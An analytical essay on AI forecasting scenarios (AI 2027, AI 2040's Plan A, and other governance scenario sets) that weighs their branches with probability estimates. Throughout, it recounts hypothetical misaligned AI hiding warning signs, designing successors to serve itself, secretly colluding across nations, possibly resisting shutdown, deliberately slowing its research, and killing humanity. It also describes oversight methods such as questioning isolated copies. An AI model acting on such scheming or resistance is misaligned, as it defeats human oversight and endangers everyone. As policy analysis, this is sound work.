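In the race ending, OpenBrain edits the written rules that Agent-4 is supposed to follow and retrains it a little. The warning signs disappear because Agent-4 has become more careful. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and in November 2027 OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally. The safety team sends more urgent memos, which the company ignores.

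By this time DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader fears American power, and his experts have persuaded him that misalignment is a real danger. He offers the United States unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause AI development. Most Americans favour negotiating, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while he is winning, and he rejects the offer.

The President's rejection of the treaty may matter as much as the committee's vote. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control, so the rejection comes just before that chance disappears. The story doesn't branch here either, so a reader who sees only the two named endings could conclude that the committee settled everything in October.

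After that, officials take most of their advice from Agent-5, so their decisions are less and less their own. In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. The American and Chinese armed forces give their AI systems a larger role because each side's system warns that the other is arming. Both governments set up special zones where AI runs robot factories with few regulations. In 2029 they agree to replace their AI systems with a shared successor, Consensus-1, which the two misaligned systems have secretly designed to serve their own interests. In 2030 Consensus-1 gets permission to expand beyond the zones, and a few months later it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

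### After a vote to slow down

In the slowdown ending, before shutting Agent-4 down, OpenBrain locks the memory that its copies share, so they have to communicate in written English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies about their earlier work. The copies can no longer coordinate their stories and contradict one another. This gives OpenBrain's leaders enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down, a second decision made with better information than the committee had for the first.

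OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which reasons in English. It speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but its overseers would notice if it plotted against them. By reading its reasoning and trying different kinds of training, they produce an aligned system, Safer-2, by January 2028.

OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent because it is working more slowly. To restore the lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the most advanced AI projects of five other American companies. The government arranges for most of their computing power to be sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20 to 50 per cent, five times what DeepCent has. The five companies' leaders could have fought this in court, but they accept places in the merged project.

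China wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if America refuses. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but the two governments agree on none of them. In February 2028 the President asks the next system, Safer-3, for advice. It describes three strategies, and he chooses to race to an overwhelming advantage rather than make a deal or hold back and let China overtake.

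The US government therefore returns to racing four months after the vote to slow down. The slowdown delays OpenBrain's arrival at superintelligence by only about four months, from December 2027 in the race ending to April 2028.

DeepCent's leaders suspect that their own system is misaligned too. They choose a safety method that is supposed not to slow them down, and it fails. In June, American diplomats offer to prove the failure if China gives them access to the system, but China suspects a trick and refuses. In July, the Chinese system secretly negotiates with OpenBrain's Safer-4 and betrays its own government in return for a share of space resources. The two systems draft a public treaty that both governments accept. In 2030, a coup ends Communist rule in China with help from the AI systems.

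| Decision | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenBrain does with Agent-4 | Retrains it briefly and lets it design Agent-5 | Isolates its copies, questions them and shuts it down |
| What OpenBrain builds next | Agent-5, which its staff can't understand | Safer-1, which is weaker but readable |
| What the US government does with other American AI companies | Nothing that the authors mention | Closes five projects and moves their computing power to OpenBrain |
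| How the US government answers China's wish to slow down | Rejects a pause in November 2027 | Makes no deal in December 2027 and chooses to race in February 2028 |
| How China responds to signs of misalignment | Offers concessions for a pause, then relies on its own AI | Chooses a quick safety method and refuses outside checks |
| What treaty the governments sign | One that two misaligned systems designed, in 2029 | One that an aligned and a misaligned system designed, in 2028 |

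### What else has to go right

A human choice may do little by itself to determine the outcome, as the last row of the table shows. In both endings, the two governments sign a treaty and replace their AI systems with one called Consensus-1. People die in the race ending because both of the systems that designed Consensus-1 are misaligned. They survive in the slowdown ending because the stronger of the two systems is aligned.

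The slowdown ending depends on OpenBrain working out how to align an AI within about three months of the vote. The online edition of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* closes with a note saying that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions. The note describes it as the authors' best guess at how humanity could muddle through with luck, hard technical work and "virtuous people winning power struggles".

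The slowdown ending also depends on Agent-4 accepting defeat. After the vote, Agent-4 mostly keeps to its assigned tasks, although it knows that the company suspects it. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a world in which Agent-4 behaves differently, because the group thinks such a system might resist being shut down. In that world, a committee could make the same choice and get a much worse result.

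Several people could also seize power with OpenBrain's help. Some committee members are tempted, but they hold back because they have scruples or don't trust one another. The committee gives both parties equal access to AI advice in the 2028 election. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee eventually surrenders its control over AI or uses it to end democracy, and calls both futures plausible. The slowdown ending therefore has a second branch, also without probabilities, between a broadly democratic future and rule by a few people.

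A reader of AI 2027 can't assume that a vote to slow down would lead to the slowdown ending. Suppose, for illustration, that a good outcome after the vote requires five things: Agent-4 doesn't resist, researchers solve alignment in time, OpenBrain stays ahead, China doesn't go to war, and nobody seizes power. If each has a probability of 0.8, given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Other routes to a good outcome could raise this figure. For example, OpenBrain might not need to stay ahead if China also solved alignment.

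The opposite assumption, that a vote to continue leads to the race ending, isn't safe either. Kokotajlo and Lifland, in *Footnotes*, remark that most AI companies are arguably aiming for something like the race ending, except that they expect their systems to be aligned from the start. That gives four combinations, and the scenario covers two of them:

| | The most powerful AI is aligned | The most powerful AI is misaligned |
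|---|---|---|
| The committee votes to continue | What most AI companies seem to expect | Race ending |
| The committee votes to slow down | Slowdown ending | Not written |

To estimate how much the vote changes the risk, a modeller would need probabilities across each row. Suppose the most powerful AI ends up aligned with probability 0.2 after a vote to continue and 0.5 after a vote to slow down, and that a misaligned one always causes a catastrophe. The slowdown vote then lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 50 per cent, which is a large effect but much smaller than the difference between extinction and prosperity that the two endings suggest.

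### How the authors wrote it

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. They began with the period up to mid-2025 and continued one period at a time until they reached an ending. They discarded the draft and started over many times. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending, and the one they reached was the race ending.

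The slowdown ending of AI 2027 was written after the race ending, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. According to the footnotes, it was harder to write because it had to reach a good result from a difficult situation. AI 2027 presents the race ending as the most plausible course of events and the slowdown ending as the most plausible way for humans to remain in control.

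About 25 tabletop exercises informed AI 2027. In these exercises, people play companies, governments and other actors and decide what each would do. More than 100 people also gave feedback, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical AI work.

Tabletop exercises are a reasonable way to study strategic choices, because players have to respond to one another. If AI 2027 had reported how often the players slowed down, readers could have compared that rough frequency with the committee's vote. The comparison would have needed some caution, since players don't face the real consequences of gambling with humanity's survival.

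A detailed story built by choosing the most likely next step each time can still be unlikely as a whole. If a story has ten uncertain steps and each has a 60 per cent chance of following from the last, the chance of the whole sequence is about 0.6 per cent. AI 2027 describes its scenario as one of many possible futures. It says that its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and that progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than depicted. By the time of the vote, the scenario relies on guessing the strategy of systems cleverer than its writers, which AI 2027 compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

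### A branch without a probability

Neither AI 2027 nor its footnotes contain a probability for the branch, although some secondary accounts say the authors gave one. We can infer that the authors thought the race ending more plausible, because they reached it first and found the other harder to write, but their estimate of the chance of a slowdown vote could still have been 10 per cent or 45 per cent.

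A member of a real oversight committee doesn't need the missing probability of each choice, because they can compare the two endings as the consequences of their options. But an insurer or a foreign government doesn't make that choice, so it has to estimate the probability itself.

The branch also depends on OpenBrain's researchers having earlier discovered signs that Agent-4 is working against them. The story treats this discovery as settled, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think it very plausible that such scheming would go unnoticed. They aren't sure how much effort or expertise a leading company would put into looking for it. If nobody noticed, no memo would reach the newspapers and the committee would have nothing to vote on.

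In the earlier example, the risk was 80 per cent after a vote to continue and 50 per cent after a vote to slow down. Suppose that OpenBrain detects the scheming half the time, and that undetected scheming also leads to a risk of 80 per cent. A rule that forced the company to slow down whenever it detected scheming would then reduce the overall risk from 80 to 65 per cent. If better tests made detection certain, the same rule would reduce it to 50 per cent. An analysis that began at the vote would miss the value of the tests.

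### Criticisms and replies

Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, thinks that only the race ending is realistic. AI 2027 had already conceded part of this in its notes on the slowdown ending, which it describes as neither a recommendation nor a plan to aim for. It still maintains that slowing down is the better choice at the vote. These positions are compatible, because slowing down can be the better choice even if it usually fails.

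Some readers doubted that the vote could happen as described, because an AI as capable as Agent-4 might talk the committee out of slowing down or escape before anyone locked its memory. One author replied that Agent-4 might be far better at AI research than at company politics, that the committee could make its decision out of Agent-4's sight, and that an early escape would have been very risky. But the author accepted that an AI skilled enough at persuasion would get its way, as it does in the race ending, and that this would count against the slowdown ending.

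Harms also objected to the assumption that one American company is well ahead of the rest. In the story, OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind, but the real companies are close together, and he thinks their rivalry matters a good deal to the outcome. Kokotajlo replied that the tabletop exercises do treat the companies separately. He now thought the race was closer than he had realised, but still considered a lead of a couple of months a reasonable guess.

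The group's later scenario gives OpenBrain two American rivals, each only one month behind. This matters to the choice between the race and slowdown endings because the committee in AI 2027 has to consider only one rival, and the President can remove the domestic ones by taking over their computing power. If three companies were almost level, a vote by one company's committee would slow only that company. The government would have to act before the company or at the same time, instead of a month later.

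Another complaint is that the two endings work as rhetoric, because a reader who sees a vote to race lead to extinction and a vote to slow down lead to prosperity will prefer to slow down, whatever the evidence for either story. In the footnotes, the authors deny that they mixed prediction with recommendation to influence events, and say they hope that what they depict doesn't happen.

I don't doubt the denial is sincere, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a contrast can sway readers even if nobody designed it to.

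A third story, in which OpenBrain slows down and humanity still loses control, would have weakened the contrast and given readers a fairer idea of what the vote can achieve. The slowdown ending is also less attractive than the summary suggests, since an unelected committee controls the world's most powerful technology and the United States comes to dominate a world government. AI 2027 promised separate policy recommendations, which the same group published in 2026 as AI 2040, calling for an international deal and a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

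### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

In July 2025, after publication, the authors added a year and a half to their median forecast for when an AI would outperform the best human programmers. In November they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their medians were somewhat later. If the committee's vote slipped by a year and a half, it would fall in April 2029, after the next presidential inauguration, so a different administration might be choosing the officials on the committee.

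Their 2026 timeline forecasts are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasts therefore leave out any choice to slow down, whether by a company pausing, as OpenAI did for two weeks in 2026, or by governments signing a treaty.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2030 if nobody slows down. The forecaster also gives a 30 per cent chance that somebody does slow down, which would cut the chance of superintelligence by 2030 to 20 per cent. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 48 per cent. A newspaper that reported the 60 per cent without its condition would overstate the forecaster's view by 12 percentage points.

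A government considering a treaty can use the 60 per cent as its estimate of what happens without one, if companies wouldn't slow down on their own. It also needs the 20 per cent for comparison, which a forecast conditional on full speed doesn't provide. The 48 per cent would be the wrong starting point because it already includes some chance of the slowdown the government is deciding on.

The condition also makes the forecast harder to check. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2030 and nobody has slowed down, that counts against a forecaster who gave it a high probability. But if companies have paused several times, the forecaster can fairly say that the condition didn't hold, and a critic would have to estimate how long the pauses delayed AI development before judging the forecast.

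## AI 2040: a recommended choice followed by forecasts

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, assumes that governments slow AI down, the opposite of what the group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, assumed. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and companies build superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030. The group recommends that governments adopt this policy, which it calls Plan A, but doesn't expect them to. It predicts what would happen if they did.

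AI 2040 is a prescriptive scenario, which assumes that somebody makes a recommended choice and then forecasts the results. This is close to a decision node written as a story. Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote this scenario, told the legal affairs site Lawfare that it assumes the government does what his group recommends. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a scenario in which America makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when they have a reason to.

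It is less clear how to classify China's agreement. In a model meant to advise the US government, offering a deal is a decision, but China's answer is a chance event. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that China's leaders probably don't worry much about losing control of AI and think time is on their side. He expects them to refuse if neither view changes, but thinks they might accept if incidents like the Hugging Face hack frightened them, or if they realised that America's larger supply of computing power would keep it ahead.

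China's response also depends on the terms of the American offer. In the group's short scenarios for the alternatives to Plan A, the talks fail because the United States won't let China check American compliance. An influence diagram would show this dependence as an arrow from the American decision to the Chinese response.

### What the two governments agree to

Plan A has four principles. The first is to buy time by forbidding companies from letting AI systems automate AI research as fast as they can. The second is research transparency, which means that companies publish what happens in the data centres where they train new models, but keep customers' conversations private and the trained models secure. The third is to let companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, which the first two principles make easier. The fourth is to make the growth in computing power reversible.

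The fourth principle addresses a danger the deal creates. Companies would keep building data centres while the deal lasted, so if it collapsed, they could race much faster than before. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that ten times the computing power makes AI research three times as fast, and a hundred times makes it ten times as fast. If companies in 2029 needed a year to get from automated research to superintelligence, a hundred times the computing power would cut that to about five weeks.

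To prevent this, each country would hold a kill switch for the other's new chips. Governments that distrusted the switches could also build their data centres where the rival could easily seize them. In the group's example, America builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada. Either side could then destroy the other's new computing power without firing missiles at its home territory. The group calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

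Each side would also want to know that the other had no secret project. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 per cent of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres, which governments could declare and inspect. The group worked through a case in which China hides smuggled chips under a hydroelectric station, and concluded that a project of that size would advance too slowly to be much of a threat for a couple of years.

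Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's far larger projects to do it in months. This is a good argument against continuing the race, but it doesn't make the deal easier to enforce. If AI research needs little computing power, both the race and the deal are more dangerous than the group thinks.

### The steps from 2029 to 2040

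Kokotajlo says readers should treat everything in the scenario as a prediction except the main recommendations. The table classifies the main events on that basis.

| When | What happens | Chosen or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes a modest AI transparency law | Forecast, though the group favours such laws |
| 2028 | AI becomes the biggest issue in the presidential election | Forecast |
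| 2029 | The US offers China a deal that both can verify | Chosen |
| 2029 | China accepts | Assumed as part of the plan |
| 2029 | Governments halt new training for about six months to set up verification | Chosen |
| Next year or two | Most other major countries join | Partly recommended, partly forecast |
| 2032–33 | The world economy grows by about 85 per cent a year | Forecast |
| Mid-2030s | AI matches the best human experts in nearly every profession | Forecast |
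| Mid to late 2030s | Governments stop companies from making AI more capable than that | Chosen |
| 2036–37 | Only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work | Forecast |
| Late 2030s | AI systems help researchers solve alignment | Forecast |
| 2040 | Governments allow superintelligence | Chosen, because alignment is solved |

Some events in AI 2040 are part recommendation and part forecast. For example, the US government sells limited rights to expand computing power and robot production, and pays the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. AI 2040 recommends a dividend for both Americans and foreigners. But it predicts that Americans would vote themselves a larger share, so foreigners get less in the scenario than it recommends.

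The recommended choice also involves more than one decision. Americans elect a president in 2032 and again in 2036, and either winner could abandon the deal. Modeling the choice as a single decision node in 2029 would mean assuming that later presidents keep the deal. AI 2040 recommends extending the pause if researchers haven't solved alignment, and possibly shortening it if alignment looks good and the deal is about to collapse, but governments may not follow this advice.

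The ending depends most on the forecast about alignment, which Kokotajlo expects to be achieved in stages. First, AI systems from different companies monitor one another, while other systems expose the monitors' weaknesses by trying to evade them. Researchers then redesign the training until it produces AI systems that are as capable as top experts and honest in every situation tested. Finally, vast numbers of these systems look for a form of alignment that would also hold in untested situations and for more capable successors.

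Kokotajlo thinks human researchers working alone would probably need more than a decade to solve the alignment problem. He finds a few years plausible with a billion honest AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast as people. He says people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect the plan to fail earlier, when officials approve systems that only seem honest. The last stage would then make matters worse by handing the alignment problem to systems that don't want it solved.

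### Plans B, C, D and S

AI 2040 includes a flowchart of options for the president who takes office in 2029. Its first question is whether to race China through the period when AI improves itself. Three of the plans involve racing, and the other two involve a deal.

| Plan | What the United States does | Effect on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| D | Lets companies race as fast as they can | None |
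| C | Adds safety rules, but only as far as its lead over China allows | Slows it by a few months |
| B | Does the same as in C, and also holds China back through strict export controls, sabotage or military strikes | Slows it somewhat more than C |
| A | Makes a verified deal for slow, public development | Delays superintelligence to 2040 |
| S | Agrees with other countries to stop creating new AI systems | Slows it the most |

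The flowchart omits some options. Kokotajlo mentions that the United States could slow down on its own and hope that China does the same. A reader commenting on the launch post for AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* pointed out that the US government might take over the AI companies. The reader thought this was politically likely if voters came to fear the companies, and doubted that a government would leave such dangerous technology in private hands. A president who nationalised the companies could still follow any of the five plans, but would change who controlled the most powerful AI.

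Kokotajlo considers Plan S much more reasonable than C or D. It would avoid most of the social upheaval in Plan A, and because regulators would approve no new systems, they couldn't approve a dangerous one by mistake. His main objection is that it would have to last. If a new president ended it after eight years, the world would have made little progress on alignment. A hidden project could also overtake everyone else, whereas under Plan A the public projects can speed up to stay ahead of it. He says he might switch to Plan S if convinced that governments could sustain such a deal for decades.

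He puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 per cent. For the race that Plan D would continue, he says only that losing control of AI is more likely than not. He gave neither interviewer a figure for B, C or S, so a reader can't tell whether he thinks Plan A is safer than a shutdown, or by how much. His case for A over S depends on which deal would last.

### Two probabilities for two questions

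Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he and his colleagues on AI 2040 put the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at between 5 and 20 per cent. His own estimate of the chance of catastrophe if they do adopt it was roughly 15 per cent, though he said his colleagues have different answers. He compared this risk, which is close to one in six, to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

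The first figure is a forecast of the chance that governments will adopt Plan A, and the second is the risk of catastrophe if they do. They are easy to confuse because their ranges overlap. Multiplying them gives a 0.75 to 3 per cent chance that governments adopt Plan A and a catastrophe follows anyway. That result leaves out catastrophes in a world without the plan, where most of the risk is.

Suppose the risk without Plan A is 60 per cent, an illustrative figure consistent with Kokotajlo's view that people will more likely than not lose control if the race continues. If the plan has a 5 per cent chance of adoption, the overall risk is 0.05 × 15 + 0.95 × 60, or about 58 per cent. With a 20 per cent chance, it is 51 per cent. Like a member of AI 2027's committee, a president deciding whether to adopt the plan should ignore the chance of adoption and compare the risks of the two options, 15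 per cent with the plan and 60 per cent without it.

However, the president can only propose the plan, and China may refuse. If China were as likely to accept as refuse, and a refusal left the risk at 60 per cent, the risk after a proposal would be 37.5 per cent. That is still much lower than 60 per cent, but a president who expected 15 per cent would have overestimated the reduction in risk by a factor of two.

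The 15 per cent may also depend on why governments adopt the plan. A government that takes AI seriously enough to choose Plan A is probably better than average at regulating it. If allies pushed a reluctant government into the deal, its regulators might be less careful and the risk might be higher. As in the first section's example of an order to release an AI system, the risk can differ depending on whether we observe a choice or somebody forces it.

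The group's tabletop exercises give a little evidence about this. Most of the roughly 100 exercises started from a point a few months before companies automate AI research. In about ten, the organisers stipulated that the American and Chinese governments had already informally agreed to something like Plan A, and those games went much better on average. In these games, the organisers largely set the governments' choice rather than observing what players chose.

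In roughly two of the ten games, the players limited computing power but left out research transparency, and made little progress on alignment over several years. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Ten games are far too few to test Kokotajlo's 15 per cent figure, though the failure rate is close to it, and the players in those two games had dropped one of the plan's main principles.

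Kokotajlo thinks the most likely way for the real plan to fail is that regulators approve a dangerous system, especially in the first few years, when they have had little time to learn. He thinks the next most likely is that the deal breaks down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan. Both failures depend on what officials do after 2029, so the 15 per cent reflects many human choices that the plan can influence but not determine.

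Both published figures are guesses, and one has since changed. Lawfare reported that by early August Kokotajlo had responded to the Hugging Face hack by raising his probability for Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent and lowering Plan D from 30 to 20. That leaves 62 per cent for the remaining plans and anything not on the flowchart. He had become more optimistic that governments would do something, but most of the probability taken from Plan D went to policies other than Plan A, the one he recommends.

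### What companies would give up on their own

Under Plan C, America can slow down by at most its lead over China, which Kokotajlo puts at about six months. The benefit depends on how much of that lead the companies would use for safety. AI Futures Project expects very little from them without government action. It thinks whichever company wins the race will be only slightly ahead, and doesn't expect that company to slow down alone to reduce the risk of extinction.

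Two of the tabletop exercises illustrate this pessimism. In one, AI systems at several companies said openly that they probably couldn't align the next generation, and recommended a pause. The players running the companies told them to go faster, because otherwise a rival would win. In the other, misaligned AI systems deliberately slowed their own research because they couldn't work out how to make their successors loyal even to them, and the human players again urged them on. The games are only weak evidence about real decisions, since the players risked nothing.

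After the scenario was published, about 1,000 employees of AI companies petitioned for the government to have the power to slow AI development and to coordinate this with other governments. Kokotajlo says OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the idea, which he found very encouraging. But this endorsement, like their leaders' calls for slower development, doesn't show that either company would stop by itself.

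Kokotajlo suggests that, before any deal, the United States could limit AI companies to using 20 per cent of their computing power for research and training, down from perhaps half now, and leave the rest for serving customers. He thinks this would slow progress by between a quarter and a half. Inspectors could check compliance fairly easily, because they would only need to know what kind of work each data centre was doing.

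### Objections and replies

Many critics think Plan A depends on too many unlikely events. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi lists this as a common complaint and replies that anyone who believes it should start working on an alternative. Kokotajlo agrees that a major deal with China is unlikely, as is any rule that makes companies go much slower, and he thinks full research transparency may be the least likely of all. If each had a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 12.5 per cent, which is within the authors' range.

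A low chance of adoption matters mainly to campaigners, who must choose what to campaign for. Suppose a campaign could raise the chance of Plan A by 2 percentage points or the chance of a milder domestic law by 10. If adopting Plan A would lower the risk by 45 points and adopting the law would lower it by 15, campaigning for the law would reduce the overall risk by 1.5 points and campaigning for Plan A by 0.9. We can't tell from the published figures which campaign is better, because they don't include how much either would change what governments do.

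Others doubt that the United States and China would ever cooperate so closely. Kokotajlo replies that governments can change their minds quickly when frightened. He cites the United States and the Soviet Union, which were hostile until Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and then planned the war against Germany together while still spying on each other. He also points to the Trump administration, which had opposed AI regulation and then ordered Anthropic to stop deploying a model because of security fears.

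His exercises only partly support this reply. Players representing the two governments often agreed to a drastic shutdown, but usually after an AI had escaped, when it was too late. In about four games, most of the world's data centres were off and an international body was planning how to restart safely, while a secret national project continued and a rogue AI moved between stolen laptops. Plan A requires the same cooperation before an AI escapes.

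Some critics accept the aim but propose a different plan. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, compares the growing stock of chips under Plan A to dry tinder. He would instead restrict new data centres and let companies keep improving their algorithms. If that deal collapsed, companies would need years to build the extra computing power, so any race that followed would be slower.

Kokotajlo calls Davidson's plan a reasonable alternative that he would be happy with. He still prefers his own version because governments can destroy a data centre but can't make people forget an algorithm. He also thinks that new kinds of AI are riskier than more copies of existing ones, and that a safe method might need ten times the computing power of an unsafe one. Davidson's plan would make it harder to provide that computing power.

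Davidson also questions whether governments would use the kill switches. A country that destroyed a rival's data centres would lose its own in retaliation, and by the 2030s much of the economy would depend on data centres. A country might therefore break the deal and expect no punishment. Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen if a new president decided that superintelligence was safe and other countries were only moderately worried, but he replies that the world would at least have had several years to study the problem. That is true, but the compute race in this case would be at its fastest, and the safeguard against it would have failed.

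Richard Ngo, another critic, argues that the scenario reinforces the idea of a race with China, because America does little in it until China agrees to a deal. Many Americans already want their government to regulate AI whatever China does. Kokotajlo largely agrees, and now wishes the story had begun with strong American rules. He thinks China would take an offer more seriously from a country that had already made some sacrifices. Slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which copy much of their work. A revised scenario would therefore begin with a choice the United States can make alone, which suits a decision node better than a deal that needs China's agreement.

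Séb Krier objects that Plan A settles too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* rejects this as a misrepresentation. Kokotajlo has said that governments in 2037 shouldn't be following a plan from 2026 and should adjust the length of the pause as they learn. *Introducing Plan A* describes a more modest purpose, setting a minimum standard for AI policy. When a politician proposes another policy, voters can ask where it leads and whether that is at least as good as Plan A. The plan can serve this purpose even if nobody adopts it. thezvi takes a similar view, recommending that people read Plan A without endorsing it.

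### The agreements governments made in 2026

Two agreements followed within about two months of the interviews. On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a series of talks with China and a channel for sharing information about AI incidents, Axios reported. Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press.

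Plan A would require much more than the September agreements. Companies would have to publish their research, and inspectors from each country would work in the other's data centres. As reported, neither agreement limits AI development or gives one country a way to check what the other is doing. The auditors in the accord also fall short of Kokotajlo's proposal. He worries that companies or governments could mislead or corrupt a small group of auditors, so he wants the public to see the evidence too.

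The incident channel is the closer match to Plan A. Kokotajlo expects a real Plan A to look more like hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant contact than like one grand treaty, and the channel could be where that starts. But a government that intended to race would also want to hear about its rival's accidents. The agreements therefore justify raising the chance of Plan A only slightly, and they don't justify changing the 15 per cent estimate, which assumes that governments adopt the plan.

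## Scenario sets divided by what governments do

AI 2040 works out one plan in detail and covers the alternatives briefly. Two other sets of scenarios describe several futures side by side. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines each of its four futures by a government strategy. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five ways that AI and the industry might develop, each with two endings.

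### Four government strategies

Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rate each trajectory on four risks: loss of control to AI, misuse by people such as terrorists, war between great powers, and lock-in, where the world gets stuck with something harmful such as a global dictatorship.

| Trajectory | What governments do | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
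| Off Switch and Halt | Build the means to stop dangerous AI worldwide, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The US takes charge of American AI development and races for dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Leave companies in charge, perhaps with help on security | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Threaten to disrupt any rival's project that goes too far | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

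In the first trajectory, governments choose whether to build an off switch and whether to use it to halt AI development, possibly for decades. The off switch is the capacity to stop development, including laws, inspectors and a way to track the chips. Barnett and Scher mainly ask governments to build one, because they think governments aren't yet willing to halt. In an influence diagram, building the off switch would be an early decision, and a government that hadn't built it couldn't choose a halt later, whatever it learned about the danger.

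In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, countries need no treaty, but each must be able to see a rival's project and disrupt it before the rival gains a decisive lead. AI companies therefore need security that keeps terrorists out but that foreign governments can still get past.

### Why Barnett and Scher accept only the halt

Barnett and Scher based the ratings on their own analysis of the scenarios, and they don't say how much risk would be acceptable. They start from two technical claims, that superintelligence built soon would by default escape human control and that learning to align it could take decades, and mostly refer readers to other work for support. They consider any strategy that reaches superintelligence quickly too dangerous because racing leaves time to solve only the easiest problems, while a halt can last as long as the research takes.

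They also object on strategic grounds that the National Project has to keep its lead, stop dangerous AI from spreading, avoid war, overcome any technical limits, align its systems, turn them into a decisive advantage and avoid abusing that power. This is a chain of conditions like Carlsmith's, but without probabilities. Failing at one of them needn't be a catastrophe, since a project that ran short of chips might just stall.

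Light-Touch could end with American dominance, with defensive technology good enough to make hostile AI harmless, or with an international agreement to monitor AI projects. Barnett and Scher doubt the defensive route because biological weapons seem easier to use than to stop. They add that all three endings require alignment to be fairly easy.

If we accept the ratings, we can prefer the halt without deciding whether war is worse than dictatorship, because no other trajectory has a lower rating for any of the four risks. Threat of Sabotage is preferable to the National Project for the same reason. But choosing between Threat of Sabotage and Light-Touch requires judging how much each risk matters, because Light-Touch has a lower risk of war but higher risks of misuse and loss of control.

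The table is less decisive than it looks, however. It leaves out benefits, so it doesn't count the economic growth and medical advances that a halt would delay. Barnett and Scher do list slower benefits and difficulty of implementation among the halt's drawbacks, but the low ratings seem to apply to a halt that governments have already achieved, not to an attempt at one.

### How one trajectory turns into another

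Barnett and Scher do not assign probabilities to the trajectories. They call Light-Touch likely in the short term but unsustainable, because governments will step in once AI affects national security. They also think the US is likely to pursue a National Project but are unsure how likely Threat of Sabotage is.

A frightening incident could move the world from Light-Touch to an off switch, while fear of China could move it to a National Project. The project's leaders might later conclude that their strategy was too dangerous and negotiate a halt, though they might have to give up power to do so. If the project succeeded, the US could impose a halt on everyone else. Threat of Sabotage could become a halt more gradually, as rivals let each other inspect data centres and dismantle some of them to slow any cheating.

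Barnett and Scher draw these routes as a tree, but they assume that the world avoids catastrophe at every step, so a route can look safer than it is. For example, the tree would show the same endpoint for a halt that governments reach directly and a halt that follows a National Project. Suppose either halt has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the National Project has a 30 per cent chance of causing one before its leaders change course. The total risk is then 10 per cent for the direct route and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37 per cent for the route through a National Project.

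### Five worlds with two endings each

Özcan and colleagues wrote their scenarios at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, to help policymakers plan under uncertainty. They place the five scenarios on two axes, the speed of AI progress and how far a few actors control the most advanced development. They chose these axes to capture the main differences between the scenarios, but say the axes aren't precisely defined and the positions are approximate.

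The online edition, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, describes the scenarios as based on the two axes, but the Centre also says the team started with 25 factors, kept nine that seemed important to decisions and fairly independent of one another, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. Two of the questions are about government choices: whether the US and China both launch huge projects to outpace each other, and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, make a binding agreement to restrict powerful AI.

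Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types. For example, it ruled out an arms race in a world where AI can't greatly speed up AI research. That removes 128 combinations, including any in which governments race because they wrongly expect a breakthrough, so the set can't show the consequences of that mistake.

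The two endings of each scenario differ for different reasons:

| Scenario | Endings | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau: AI progress slows | A bright winter / Decentralised mayhem | Whether one company's giant training run succeeds |
| Big AI: a few American companies dominate | The agent economy / Silicon blackmail | How far abroad US limits on open models reach, and whether Europe has a competitive AI company |
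| Diplomacy: governments cooperate after an incident | Licensed utopia / Unstable pause | Progress on alignment, then what governments do with it |
| Arms race: the US and China compete for military AI | Hot war / Multipolar world | Whether China invades Taiwan or blockades it, and how the US responds |
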